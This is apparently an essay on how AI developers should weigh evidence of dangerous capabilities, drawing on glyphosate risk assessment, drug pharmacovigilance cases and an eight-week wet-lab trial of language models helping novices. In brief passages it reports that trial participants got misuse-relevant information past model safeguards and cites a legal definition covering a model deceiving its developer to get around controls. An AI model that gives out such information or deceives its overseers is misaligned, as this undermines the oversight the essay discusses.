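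Finally, assessors integrate the evidence, checking whether the lines are consistent and independent. Independence matters because overlapping evidence can be counted twice. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% chance that its model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 19. It then gets a benchmark score that is three times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, an expert assessment that is four times as likely, and a small trial result that is twice as likely. Alone, these would raise the probability to 14%, 17% and 10% respectively. If they are independent, the developer can multiply the starting odds by all three ratios, which gives odds of 24 to 19, or a 56% chance of danger. But if the experts based their opinion on the same kind of knowledge that the benchmark tests, so that the benchmark score adds no further evidence, the odds are 8 to 19, or a 30% chance.

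Hardy and colleagues want assessors to report the range of possible answers and, where they can, the probability of each. Assessors should give a single answer only after agreeing with the decision-makers how much support is enough, because that choice is part of managing the risk. Jeffrey recommended much the same division of labour in 1956.

### Glyphosate: hazard or risk?

Experts who weigh all the evidence can still reach opposite conclusions. Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the most widely used herbicide in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" (Group 2A), citing limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. European regulators then concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency judged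 it "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" at the doses relevant to its assessment.

A common explanation is that the agencies were answering different questions. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk is the probability of harm at a given level of exposure. Kabat (2019), in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?*, complains that IARC, unlike virtually all other agencies, assesses hazard and so counts evidence that may have nothing to do with actual human exposure. IARC defends its practice by arguing that exposure may be widespread and that its level is unknown in many populations.

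The distinction explains part of the disagreement with the EPA. Benbrook (2019), in *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions*, points out that the EPA concentrated on residues in food and did not address the generally higher exposures of people who spray the herbicide for a living. A joint expert panel of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency concluded in 2016 that glyphosate might cause cancer in mice at very high doses but was unlikely to do so in people through their diet. That conclusion is compatible with IARC's classification.

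The difference between assessing hazard and assessing risk explains much less of IARC's disagreement with EU regulators over glyphosate. EU regulators also assess hazard, with nearly the same definitions of sufficient and limited evidence, and they decided that glyphosate did not qualify as a carcinogen. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) compared the 53 pesticides that both IARC and the EU had assessed. The classifications matched for 29 of them, and where they differed, the EU's was slightly more often the stricter.

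A dangerous capability finding is closer to evidence of a hazard than to an estimate of risk. Someone who calls a finding irrelevant because few people would attempt an attack is therefore disputing the risk, and might still accept the finding itself.

### Which glyphosate studies counted

Two groups with a stake in the dispute over glyphosate explain the agencies' split differently. Tarazona and colleagues, who worked on the European assessment, attribute it to differences in evidence, methods and aims. Chartres, Sass and colleagues (2022), in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely*, attribute most of it to how the agencies read the animal studies. Kurt Straif, a co-author, headed IARC's Monographs programme when it assessed glyphosate.

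One mouse study illustrates the disagreement between IARC and the European regulators. Kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 untreated males, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 males at the low, middle and high doses. A standard test for a rising trend across all four groups gives a p-value of about 3%, while a direct comparison of the highest dose with no dose gives about 32%. IARC counted the trend as evidence, but the European regulators discounted it, partly because the direct comparison was not significant.

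The EPA reasoned in the same way. Chartres and colleagues object that it was ignoring its own guidelines, under which significance on either test is enough to reject chance as the explanation. Requiring significance on both tests reduces false alarms but means more dangers are missed. The regulators reply that assessors were looking at many tumour types in both sexes across a dozen studies, so they should expect some trends to arise by chance.

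The regulators had a better argument about the dose. The mice with three tumours had eaten 4,841 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, almost five times the recommended maximum for such studies, and they showed signs of poisoning. Very high doses can kill cells, and tumours can develop as the tissue regrows, even if the substance would not cause cancer at lower doses. IARC's experts included these results anyway. This brings back a version of the hazard question, because people have to decide whether a substance that causes tumours only at poisonous doses counts as a carcinogen.

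The regulators also accepted five rodent studies that IARC had not used, because IARC relies on public information and had access only to published summaries of much of the industry's research. Tarazona and colleagues argue that the larger set revealed inconsistent results, but they also report that both of the additional mouse studies contained significant trends, including a second one for kidney tumours. The extra studies were therefore reassuring only to someone who already accepted the regulators' reasons for discounting trends. Chartres and colleagues cite a later pooled analysis that adjusted for differences between the studies and found consistent results for many of the tumours.

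The choice of studies mattered more for the evidence on DNA damage. Benbrook counted one positive result in 52 company tests of pure glyphosate, compared with 35 in 52 published tests. For complete herbicide products, which also contain other chemicals, none of the 43 company tests was positive, compared with 49 of the 65 published ones. IARC relied mostly on published work, and the EPA relied mostly on company tests. The EPA had considered 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables.

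The company tests and the published tests were of different kinds, so the difference in their results doesn't by itself show that the companies hid the danger or that journals prefer to publish alarming results, though either might be true. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria, whereas 27 of the 29 tests for direct DNA damage from pure glyphosate came from the published literature. Tarazona and colleagues think many of the positive results reflected dying cells in animals that researchers had injected with nearly lethal doses. They also note that some other ingredients in herbicides are far more toxic to cells than glyphosate is.

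IARC and the European experts used the same studies of people. Some studies comparing cancer patients with healthy people had linked glyphosate to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, but studies that followed people over time had not confirmed the link. IARC called this evidence limited, while most of the European experts called it "very limited" and thought it insufficient for any classification. Tarazona and colleagues believe that IARC found the link more plausible because it had already accepted the animal and mechanistic evidence. If so, IARC did not assess the human evidence independently, and one disputed judgement about mice affected two of the three ratings.

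The dispute continues. *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity, describes three analyses that researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released in November before peer review. The EPA expects to finish an updated assessment early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). The US Supreme Court has blocked thousands of lawsuits over Roundup's lack of a cancer warning (Whitehurst and Lieb, 2026, *Supreme Court ruling blocks thousands of lawsuits against maker of Roundup weedkiller*).

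### Uncertainty factors

Regulators can set a safe limit without resolving every dispute of this kind. They take the highest dose at which an animal study found no harm and divide it by uncertainty factors, usually 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals and another 10 in case some people are more sensitive than others.

For glyphosate, the most sensitive animals were pregnant rabbits, which showed no harm at 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. The acceptable daily intake for people is therefore

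50 / (10 × 10) = 0.5 milligrams per kilogram,

or 30 milligrams a day for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. For people who work with the herbicide, regulators divided by a further 5, because the rabbits had absorbed only about 20% of what they swallowed. That gives a limit of 0.1 for the amount that actually enters the body.

Tarazona and colleagues estimate that long-term exposure from food in Europe is below 1% of the daily limit. The mouse tumours that IARC counted were most common at roughly 2,000 to 10,000 times that limit, so which agency was right hardly matters for someone eating bread or lentils. It may matter more for people near the spraying, because some estimates of exposure for children who enter a recently sprayed area exceeded the regulators' proposed limit.

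The method works only if there is a dose below which the substance does no harm. Regulators do not assume this for chemicals that cause cancer by directly damaging DNA, so they first have to determine whether a chemical acts this way. The starting dose is also only as reliable as the study behind it, since a small study can easily miss a rare harm.

AI developers could similarly set a warning threshold below the level of ability they consider dangerous. They would replace the factor for species with an allowance for the gap between a test and a real attack, including the chance that evaluators had failed to elicit the model's full ability. The factor for individuals would become an allowance for users who gain much more from the model than the average trial participant. Anthropic left such a margin in its weapons planning trial for Opus 4, though a far smaller one than toxicologists use.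 The improvement it associated with significant additional risk was about 1.8 times the largest improvement it would accept.

But dividing by 100 would make no sense for most AI tests. If a score of 80% on a four-option multiple-choice test indicated danger, the warning threshold would be 0.8%, far below the 25% a model would score by guessing at random. A margin based on the pace of progress would be more useful. If scores typically rise by ten points between one round of testing and the next, a developer should act at least ten points below the dangerous level, and further below if it doubts that its tests drew out the model's full ability. Toxicologists can also check their factors against many chemicals studied in both animals and people, whereas AI developers have very few cases in which they can compare a test result with the harm that followed.

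### Does "weight of evidence" name a method?

Critics complain that "weight of evidence" often stands for no method at all. Weed (2005), in *Weight of Evidence*, reviewed 92 scientific papers that used the phrase. In some, it meant a particular procedure, such as a systematic review or a list of causal criteria. In others, it was a metaphor for a collection of studies or a label for a theoretical framework. Many did not define it. Weed recommended that anyone who uses the term fully describe the method behind it.

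Without such a description, outsiders cannot tell whether experts weighed the evidence or merely announced a conclusion. Hardy and colleagues admit that EFSA's own experts had mostly not explained how they weighed it. Chartres and colleagues give an example. Between 2016 and 2018, four agencies set guideline limits for PFOA, an industrial chemical, in human blood. Two based their limits on animal studies and arrived at 89 and 30 nanograms per millilitre, while the other two used studies of people and arrived at 9 and 2. Researchers who later examined the four assessments found that the agencies had not documented why they preferred one kind of evidence to the other.

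Defenders of the approach reply that explicit rating rules make such choices visible, and the glyphosate case supports them. Under IARC's current rules, adopted after its decision on the herbicide, anyone can work out which ratings would have to change to alter glyphosate's classification. If the animal evidence were less than sufficient, glyphosate would stay in Group 2A, because the mechanistic evidence is strong. If the mechanistic evidence were weak as well, it would fall to Group 2B. It would reach Group 3 only if the human evidence were also inadequate. The European regulators had to disagree with IARC about all three kinds of evidence to reach their conclusion, and a reader can examine each disagreement separately.

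Applying rules still requires judgement. Two panels can share a definition of limited evidence and still disagree about whether a study meets it, as IARC and the Europeans did. Chartres and colleagues report that scientists disagreed substantially about the quality of studies of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, even when they applied the same criteria. Reports signed by a whole committee tend to conceal such differences. IARC's rules allow its experts to publish competing interpretations and say how much support each one had, which seems better than presenting a consensus that does not exist.

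Explicit rules would be especially valuable for an AI developer assessing its own model, provided it published them before seeing the results, for the same reason researchers pre-register trials.

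## The case for matching the response to the signal, as drug safety does

A full assessment of the evidence can take months or years, and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime. Drug regulators face this problem with every medicine they approve. Trials before approval often include only a few thousand people, so a side effect that affects one patient in 50,000 usually comes to light after the drug is on sale. Regulators act before such harms are proven, but they don't pull a drug at the first report. They choose the action that the current evidence justifies, usually starting with simple steps that they can undo, and revise their response as they learn more.

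The decision rule supports this approach because each action has its own threshold. In the earlier example, filters were worthwhile above a 0.3% chance of danger and a delay above 10%. A developer whose estimate rises from 1% to 5% to 20% as results come in should add filters at 1% and delay the release only at 20%. If the developer asks only whether the model is dangerous, it has to use one threshold for both actions, and will either add the filters too late or delay the release too soon.

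### How a signal moves through the European system

In drug safety, a signal is the first hint that a drug may cause a harm, or that a known side effect may have a new aspect, such as a higher frequency. Many signals come from doctors, patients and companies reporting suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs a database that received nearly 1.8 million of these reports in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).

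EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the stages of handling a signal. Regulators detect possible signals by screening the database of reports, at least every six months for most drugs. They then validate each signal by checking whether the reports contain enough evidence to justify more work. The evidence for a link is stronger if the harm began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and had no other obvious cause.

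An expert or a national regulator has 30 days to confirm that a validated signal deserves the attention of the EU's drug-safety committee. The committee prioritises the signal by considering how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people take the drug and whether they have alternatives. For a full assessment, the company normally gets two months to supply data and the committee takes two more to evaluate the data. The committee then recommends one or more actions.

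| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Nothing changes for patients |
| Request for more data | The company reviews its records or runs a new study |
| Updated product information | The label and leaflet warn of the harm |
| Letters or training for doctors | Doctors learn how to prevent or spot the harm |
| Restricted use | Some patients can no longer get the drug |
| Suspension or withdrawal | Patients in general can no longer get it |

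Regulators can act on a confirmed signal before the assessment ends, even though the signal does not mean that the drug caused the harm. Companies must report the most urgent problems within three working days.

Most signals never lead to a drastic step. In 2025 EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the committee took up 33 that the agency had validated and 27 from national regulators. Of those 60, 26 led to updated product information, 12 to routine monitoring and one to a formal review of the drug. The other 21 were still open at the end of the year. Regulators can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage because each one uses up only staff time.

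The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tells the public about signals before it has reached any conclusion. A 2007 law requires it to post potential signals of serious risks every quarter. The FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a drug's appearance on the list does not mean the drug causes the harm, and that the agency is not suggesting patients stop taking it. The FDA may later decide that no action is needed, or it may change the label or suspend or withdraw the drug. OpenAI did something similar when it announced its first, weaker finding about Astra.

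### The reporting ratio

Nobody can study 1.8 million reports one by one, so regulators use statistics to decide which to read first. A simple one is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose a database holds 400 reports about one drug, and 12 of them mention liver failure. For all other drugs together, 300 of 100,000 reports mention it. The ratio is

(12 / 400) / (300 / 100,000) = 3% / 0.3% = 10.

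Liver failure therefore makes up ten times as large a share of this drug's reports as of other drugs' reports.

The usual screening criteria are a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the drug and the harm were unrelated, and a value of 4 corresponds to a p-value just under 5%. In this example, there were 12 reports when about 1.2 would be expected, and chi-squared is about 85.

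Many screening systems instead look at the lower end of the confidence interval, which is about 5.7 in this case (the upper end is about 17.7). EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) warns that setting the threshold for the lower end above 1 could miss real harms that are only modestly more common with the drug. If there are too many false alarms, it says requiring more reports is better than raising this threshold. Thresholds that are too low also reduce safety, because staff chasing false alarms have less time for real ones.

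EMA's *Signal management* describes a list of serious conditions that drugs often cause. Regulators give reports of these conditions special attention regardless of the statistical ratio. An AI developer could likewise name a few abilities that specialists would always review, even if the model's overall score looked reassuring.

The ratio does not estimate a patient's risk, because the database does not record how many people took the drug. The 400 reports might come from 10,000 patients or from 10 million. Doctors also report only some of the harms they see. If a news story prompted them to report 24 more cases of liver failure, the ratio would jump from 10 to 28 even though the drug was no more dangerous. If a different drug became notorious for liver failure and attracted 1,200 such reports, the first drug's ratio would fall to 2.

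A high ratio also doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. A hepatitis drug would probably have a high ratio for liver failure even if it were harmless, because hepatitis itself damages the liver. Still, the ratio tends to be higher for drugs that later studies find riskier, so it is a reasonable guide to which drugs to investigate.

### Rofecoxib

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx in 1999. A trial of about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis, published in November 2000, found that it was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. But 20 people taking rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 in the naproxen group, which was nearly the same size. The published article reported only 17 of the 20.

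This difference was easily significant, since chance would produce such an uneven split only about 0.15% of the time. People disagreed about what it meant. The trial had no placebo group, and Merck argued that naproxen had prevented heart attacks. That was possible, because naproxen makes blood less likely to clot, but it would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. Merck could also point to a 2001 pooled analysis, which it had funded, that found no excess of heart attacks compared with placebo.

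The FDA added a trial's heart findings to the label of the painkiller Vioxx in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it prevented colon polyps found 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patients a year on the drug, compared with 0.78 on placebo.

Later that year, Peter Jüni and colleagues argued in *The Lancet* that Merck should have withdrawn rofecoxib several years earlier. They pooled the trials in order of date and found that, by the end of 2000, people on the drug had suffered 2.3 times as many heart attacks as people in the comparison groups (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Merck objected that they had combined trials against placebo with trials against naproxen. Jüni and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two kinds of trial, but with only about 60 heart attacks to analyze, they could easily have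 missed a difference.

Merck's objection is a fair reason to doubt that the evidence justified withdrawal in 2000, but a poor reason for doing so little instead. Even a modest chance that rofecoxib was the cause would have justified a prominent warning, advice against prescribing the drug to people with heart disease, and a trial designed mainly to measure the heart risk. About two million people were taking the drug when Merck withdrew it. If their extra risk matched that in the polyp trial, each month of delay led to about 1,200 heart attacks, strokes and similar events.

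The main danger of a graduated response is that a small first step can become the whole response if nobody has to decide by a fixed date whether to go further.

### Rosiglitazone

In May 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski published a pooled analysis of 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia, in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%, with a 95% interval from 3% to 98%, so the result was barely statistically significant. It also depended on the method, because other statisticians got smaller, non-significant estimates when they handled the trials with no heart attacks differently.

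The FDA added a prominent warning that November. In September 2010 it restricted the drug to patients who could not control their diabetes with other medicines, and European regulators suspended it. The FDA also ordered an independent review of a trial with about 4,400 patients. The review estimated that heart attacks were about 13% more common with the drug, but the uncertainty interval ran from 20% less common to roughly 60% more common. In November 2013 the FDA announced that it would lift most of the restrictions.

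The evidence does not quite show that this was a false alarm, though people often describe it that way. The interval from the review still included the 43% increase that Nissen and Wolski had estimated. The FDA had concluded that the evidence no longer justified the restrictions, which is a weaker finding than that the drug is safe. The restrictions had been reasonable because most patients could take something else, but they were harder to reverse than they looked. Doctors had switched to other drugs, sales never recovered, and the drug did not return to the European market.

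From 2008, because of the signal, the FDA also told makers of new diabetes drugs to show before approval that the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for heart risk was below 1.8 times the comparison group's risk. If it was 1.3 times or more, they usually had to run another trial after approval. An AI developer could adopt a similar staged standard, with a loose limit on possible uplift for release to a few customers and a tighter one for general release.

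### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain and had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help form clots. One of the women had died. Americans had received about 6.8 million doses.

The clots were alarming mainly because they occurred with low platelets. That combination is extremely rare, and European regulators had just linked it to AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. The number of clots was not extraordinary in itself. Estimates of how often such clots occur anyway vary widely, but if the rate is ten per million people a year, two or three of 6.8 million people would have one in any two-week period, and six or more would have one about 5% of the time.

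The agencies lifted the pause after ten days. By then they knew of 15 cases, three of them fatal, after about eight million doses. They judged that the vaccine's benefits outweighed this risk and added a warning. The pause had given them time to find more cases and to tell doctors that heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make this condition worse. It also did relatively little harm, because the US had plenty of two other vaccines. A country that depended on this one would have needed stronger evidence to justify the same pause.

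The agencies remained open to revising their 2021 decision, and in May 2022, after more cases, the FDA limited the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another one.

### If-then commitments as a ladder of actions

AI developers' nearest equivalent to this system is the if-then commitment. In the version Karnofsky described in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, the developer delays the model if the promised protections are not ready. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen AI companies had promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below those thresholds.

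Some developers also set an early warning threshold. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had crossed such a threshold for cyberattacks but had not reached the dangerous level. The company responded by speeding up its work on safeguards. This is close to how a drug regulator treats a signal, because the evidence was too weak to justify the main response but strong enough to justify a smaller one.

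Most if-then commitments are cruder than the European drug safety system because they tie one set of protections to one threshold and leave open what the developer will do about weaker evidence. Amazon's near miss on chemical weapons, for example, could have counted as a signal under a procedure like the European one, and someone would have had to decide within 30 days whether to investigate further.

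Deadlines may be the most useful feature to copy. A developer could promise to issue a written decision, with reasons, within a month of any early warning, and another once further tests are complete. This would take little effort and would guard against what happened with rofecoxib. However, the European timetable is too slow for AI. Confirmation and one round of assessment take about five months, while OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after announcing its first warning.

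### Counting AI incidents

Drug regulators rely heavily on reports of harm after approval, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends a similar reporting system for AI. Some reporting duties already exist. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the EU's AI Act gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days for other serious incidents. California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

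Neither the EU nor California gives the public usable data on AI incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that EU authorities have no mandate to pool and publish the reports they receive, and that California does not require public disclosure. Researchers therefore depend on databases of news stories, which overrepresent dramatic events and English-language coverage.

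These databases also lack data on exposure, meaning how much people use the systems. If use triples and the danger per use stays the same, incidents triple too. More press attention can also raise the count, even if nothing else changes.

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and exposure separately. They tried this on conversations in which Americans sought a chatbot's support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimate that the number of such conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and that the number in which the chatbot encouraged the person, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The number of conversations that went badly therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7, while their share of the total fell from 60% to about 33%.

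Their scheme then links each pattern to a response. If exposure and harm per use are both rising, they call the problem escalating and say it needs urgent attention. If exposure is rising but harm per use is falling, as in the chatbot case, they call it mitigating and recommend continued monitoring. If exposure is falling but harm per use is rising, they recommend targeted protection. If neither is rising, they recommend no change of course.

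The chatbot estimate is shaky because it applies OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of users was falling and Google had published nothing comparable. After allowing for uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that the problem is mitigating at only 59%. The label "mitigating" could also mislead, because a total that grows by two-thirds in a year may well justify stronger safeguards even if each conversation has become safer.

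A related proposal is based on how health agencies track epidemics. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) sort each type of incident into one of six phases, which range from no known cases, through rapid expansion, to rare cases that are under control. Each phase has its own policy responses, such as early monitoring, mandatory reporting or audits.

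They tested the method on self-driving cars because California requires companies to report both collisions and miles driven. News reports were a poor substitute for the official data. The phase inferred from the news matched the phase inferred from official collision reports in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The number of incidents in the news stayed flat while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it only weakly supports their suggestion that the incidents are due to growing use rather than growing danger.

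Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should choose the phase, using the statistics as one input. This seems right given how badly the automatic method did, though they have not yet tested expert choice with an independent panel.

Better data would help more than better formulas. A drug company does not know how many of its tablets people swallow, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can count every conversation. Much of the chatbot estimate relied on OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. If regulators required every large developer to publish such figures, researchers could calculate rates of harm for AI more easily than drug regulators can for medicines.

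Regulators would also need to see the underlying reports, because companies may spot or report few signals themselves. In a European pilot from 2018 to 2025, drug companies had to search the EU database for signals about selected drugs. They sent in 61 separate notifications. Regulators considered 13 of these valid and confirmed one, according to EMA. Companies could also report signals in other ways. The EU has since ended the requirement to send such notifications.

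### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drugs harm patients one at a time, so regulators could learn from six cases with the Johnson & Johnson vaccine and act before there were hundreds. If a model helped someone release an engineered virus, the first case might be the catastrophe, and it would be too late to adjust the response. A system that relies on reports of harm suits fraud or bad medical advice much better than biological weapons.

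For rare catastrophes, the signals have to come from tests before release and from near misses, such as when a user repeatedly asks for help with a pathogen and the model refuses. Aviation and other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident mainly covers harm that has already happened. California's is somewhat broader and includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

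People who misuse AI hide what they do, whereas patients usually have no reason to conceal a side effect. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either AI-assisted cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported. A low count of malicious incidents is therefore much less reassuring than a low count of side effects.

The other important difference is that regulators can withdraw a drug. New harm usually stops soon after patients stop taking it. Abraham and colleagues illustrate why this matters by comparing self-driving cars with deepfakes. After one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, the company immediately suspended its whole fleet. Deepfake software had already spread to thousands of anonymous users, so nobody could recall it. By the researchers' measure, deepfake incidents rose to a higher level in March 2022 and stayed there for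 the remaining 43 months of data.

A model hosted on its developer's servers is more like the cars, while one with published weights is more like the deepfake software. Even a hosted model is not exactly like a drug, because someone who has already obtained a working plan for a weapon keeps it after the developer withdraws the model.

The graduated approach needs two changes for the most dangerous abilities. The first response to a credible signal should include some protection, such as filters or limited access, as well as further tests, because no later step can undo a catastrophe. Developers should also resolve any serious signal before publishing a model's weights.

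Cyberattacks suit the drug-safety approach better than biological weapons do, because attacks are frequent, most do limited damage, and defenders can often repair a flaw once they know about it. OpenAI's staged release of Astra's cyber abilities resembles drug regulation in that the company could widen or narrow access as it learned how people used the model.

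## What an evaluation that finds no clear effect can show

Many evaluations of AI models produce no clear signal of the kind drug regulators respond to. When a trial finds no significant difference, the developer has to decide whether the model is safe or the trial was too weak to tell. Such a finding is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have produced a different result. The four views disagree about how to interpret it, and the largest laboratory trial so far is a good test of each.

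### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports the results of a trial run by Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. From late June to late August 2025, participants could work in a real laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week.

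The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core of the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

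The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, without their usual safety classifiers. They got access to GPT-5 two weeks before the study ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P-value (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core workflow | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
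| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, counting only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Active Site had registered the core workflow as its main outcome, and the model group did slightly worse on it. The cell culture results look better for the models, but they are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers tested four tasks separately, so a Bonferroni correction would lower the significance threshold to about 0.0125. The analysis with the lowest p-value in the table also excludes 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions, and their reasons may have differed between the groups.

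Because so few people finished, the researchers combined all five tasks in one Bayesian analysis. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some benefit. They had not planned this analysis, but other versions of it gave broadly similar results.

The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the results as suggesting a positive trend. That is fair, but the lead at 21 steps is weaker evidence than it seems, because everyone who reaches a late step of a task has already passed the earlier ones. A few more capable people in the model group could have produced much of the pattern.

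### What the trial could have detected

When Active Site planned the trial, it assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete the core workflow. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given the trial 90% power to detect the difference. Experts and professional forecasters expected lower rates, 12% and 27%. Only nine of the 153 participants completed the workflow, which left very little data for comparing the groups.

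The researchers calculate that, with the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had 73% power to detect a tripling.

These figures determine how reassuring the result should be. Suppose someone began with even odds that the models either doubled novices' odds of success or made no difference. A trial like this would find nothing significant 64% of the time if the models doubled the odds, and about 95% of the time if they did nothing. The probability of a doubling therefore falls from 50% to

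0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 40%.

If the alternative were a tripling, the same calculation would lower 50% to 22%. With the 90% power that Active Site had planned for, the result would have been about 10%.

The exact counts are more informative than the lack of a significant result alone. They slightly favoured the internet group, which lowers the probability of a doubling to about 30% and is modestly reassuring.

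The trial was more informative about large effects. A 95% interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes the gain of nearly 22 points that the researchers had planned for. It also excludes a gain of 15 points, which Luca Righetti, a co-author of the trial, gives in METR (2026) as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. But when few people succeed, a small gain in percentage points can be large in relative terms. If 6.6% of would-be attackers could do the work without a model, an extra 6.6 points would double the number of capable attackers.

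### How the four views read the same data

Someone who requires statistical significance would not restrict a model because of Active Site's trial, but should not call the models safe either, since the trial would have missed a doubling of the odds nearly two times in three. Detecting a doubling with 80% power would take roughly 320 people per group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

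Under the strong precautionary standard, the verdict depends on how much uplift the developer would accept. The pooled estimate's upper limit of 2.62 rules out a fivefold improvement, but not a twofold one. That limit is also slightly below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable in its planning trial for Claude Opus 4, although that figure applied to scores for written plans. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. A developer that considers such a doubling unacceptable could therefore be somewhat reassured by the trial, but only about models from mid-2025.

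The trial is more relevant to laboratory work than any benchmark and much larger than the trial at Los Alamos, whose results also slightly favoured the models. People who weigh all the evidence would add it to what they already know and probably conclude that models in mid-2025 helped novices a little in the laboratory. They would also notice that five people completed the core workflow using only the internet, and that more than half of the internet group grew cells, which experts had expected to be hard. A trial of uplift measures what the model adds, so it can find no effect even when the danger without the model is considerable.

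A response in proportion to this evidence would be inexpensive safeguards and another trial. The pooled estimate implies a roughly 13% probability that models more than doubled novices' success on a typical task. If a doubling counts as dangerous, that is far above the 0.3% threshold for filters in the earlier example and slightly above the 10% threshold for a delay. The example used invented costs, but it shows that a trial with no significant result can still leave a high enough probability of danger to justify action.

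Righetti's proposal is closest to this last view. He wants large trials about twice a year to check whether benchmarks are still a good guide, with developers relying on benchmarks for the releases in between. He would limit this to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, and he wants safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed, because building them takes months. Using benchmarks between trials is practical because a trial can take a long time. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a leading biology benchmark, but it occupied a team of four for over a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running.

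### Why models helped more at a computer

Zhang's trial, which found that models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based problems, used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Experts also answered four of the question sets, using the internet but no models, and novices with models beat them on three. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

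Zhang tested work that people can do at a computer, such as answering virology questions, interpreting research and writing code for biological design. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. In this kind of work, the model can supply the answer, and the person only has to ask for it and copy it down. In a laboratory, a person also has to keep cells free of contamination and recognise when they look unhealthy. Both groups in Active Site's trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because these skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

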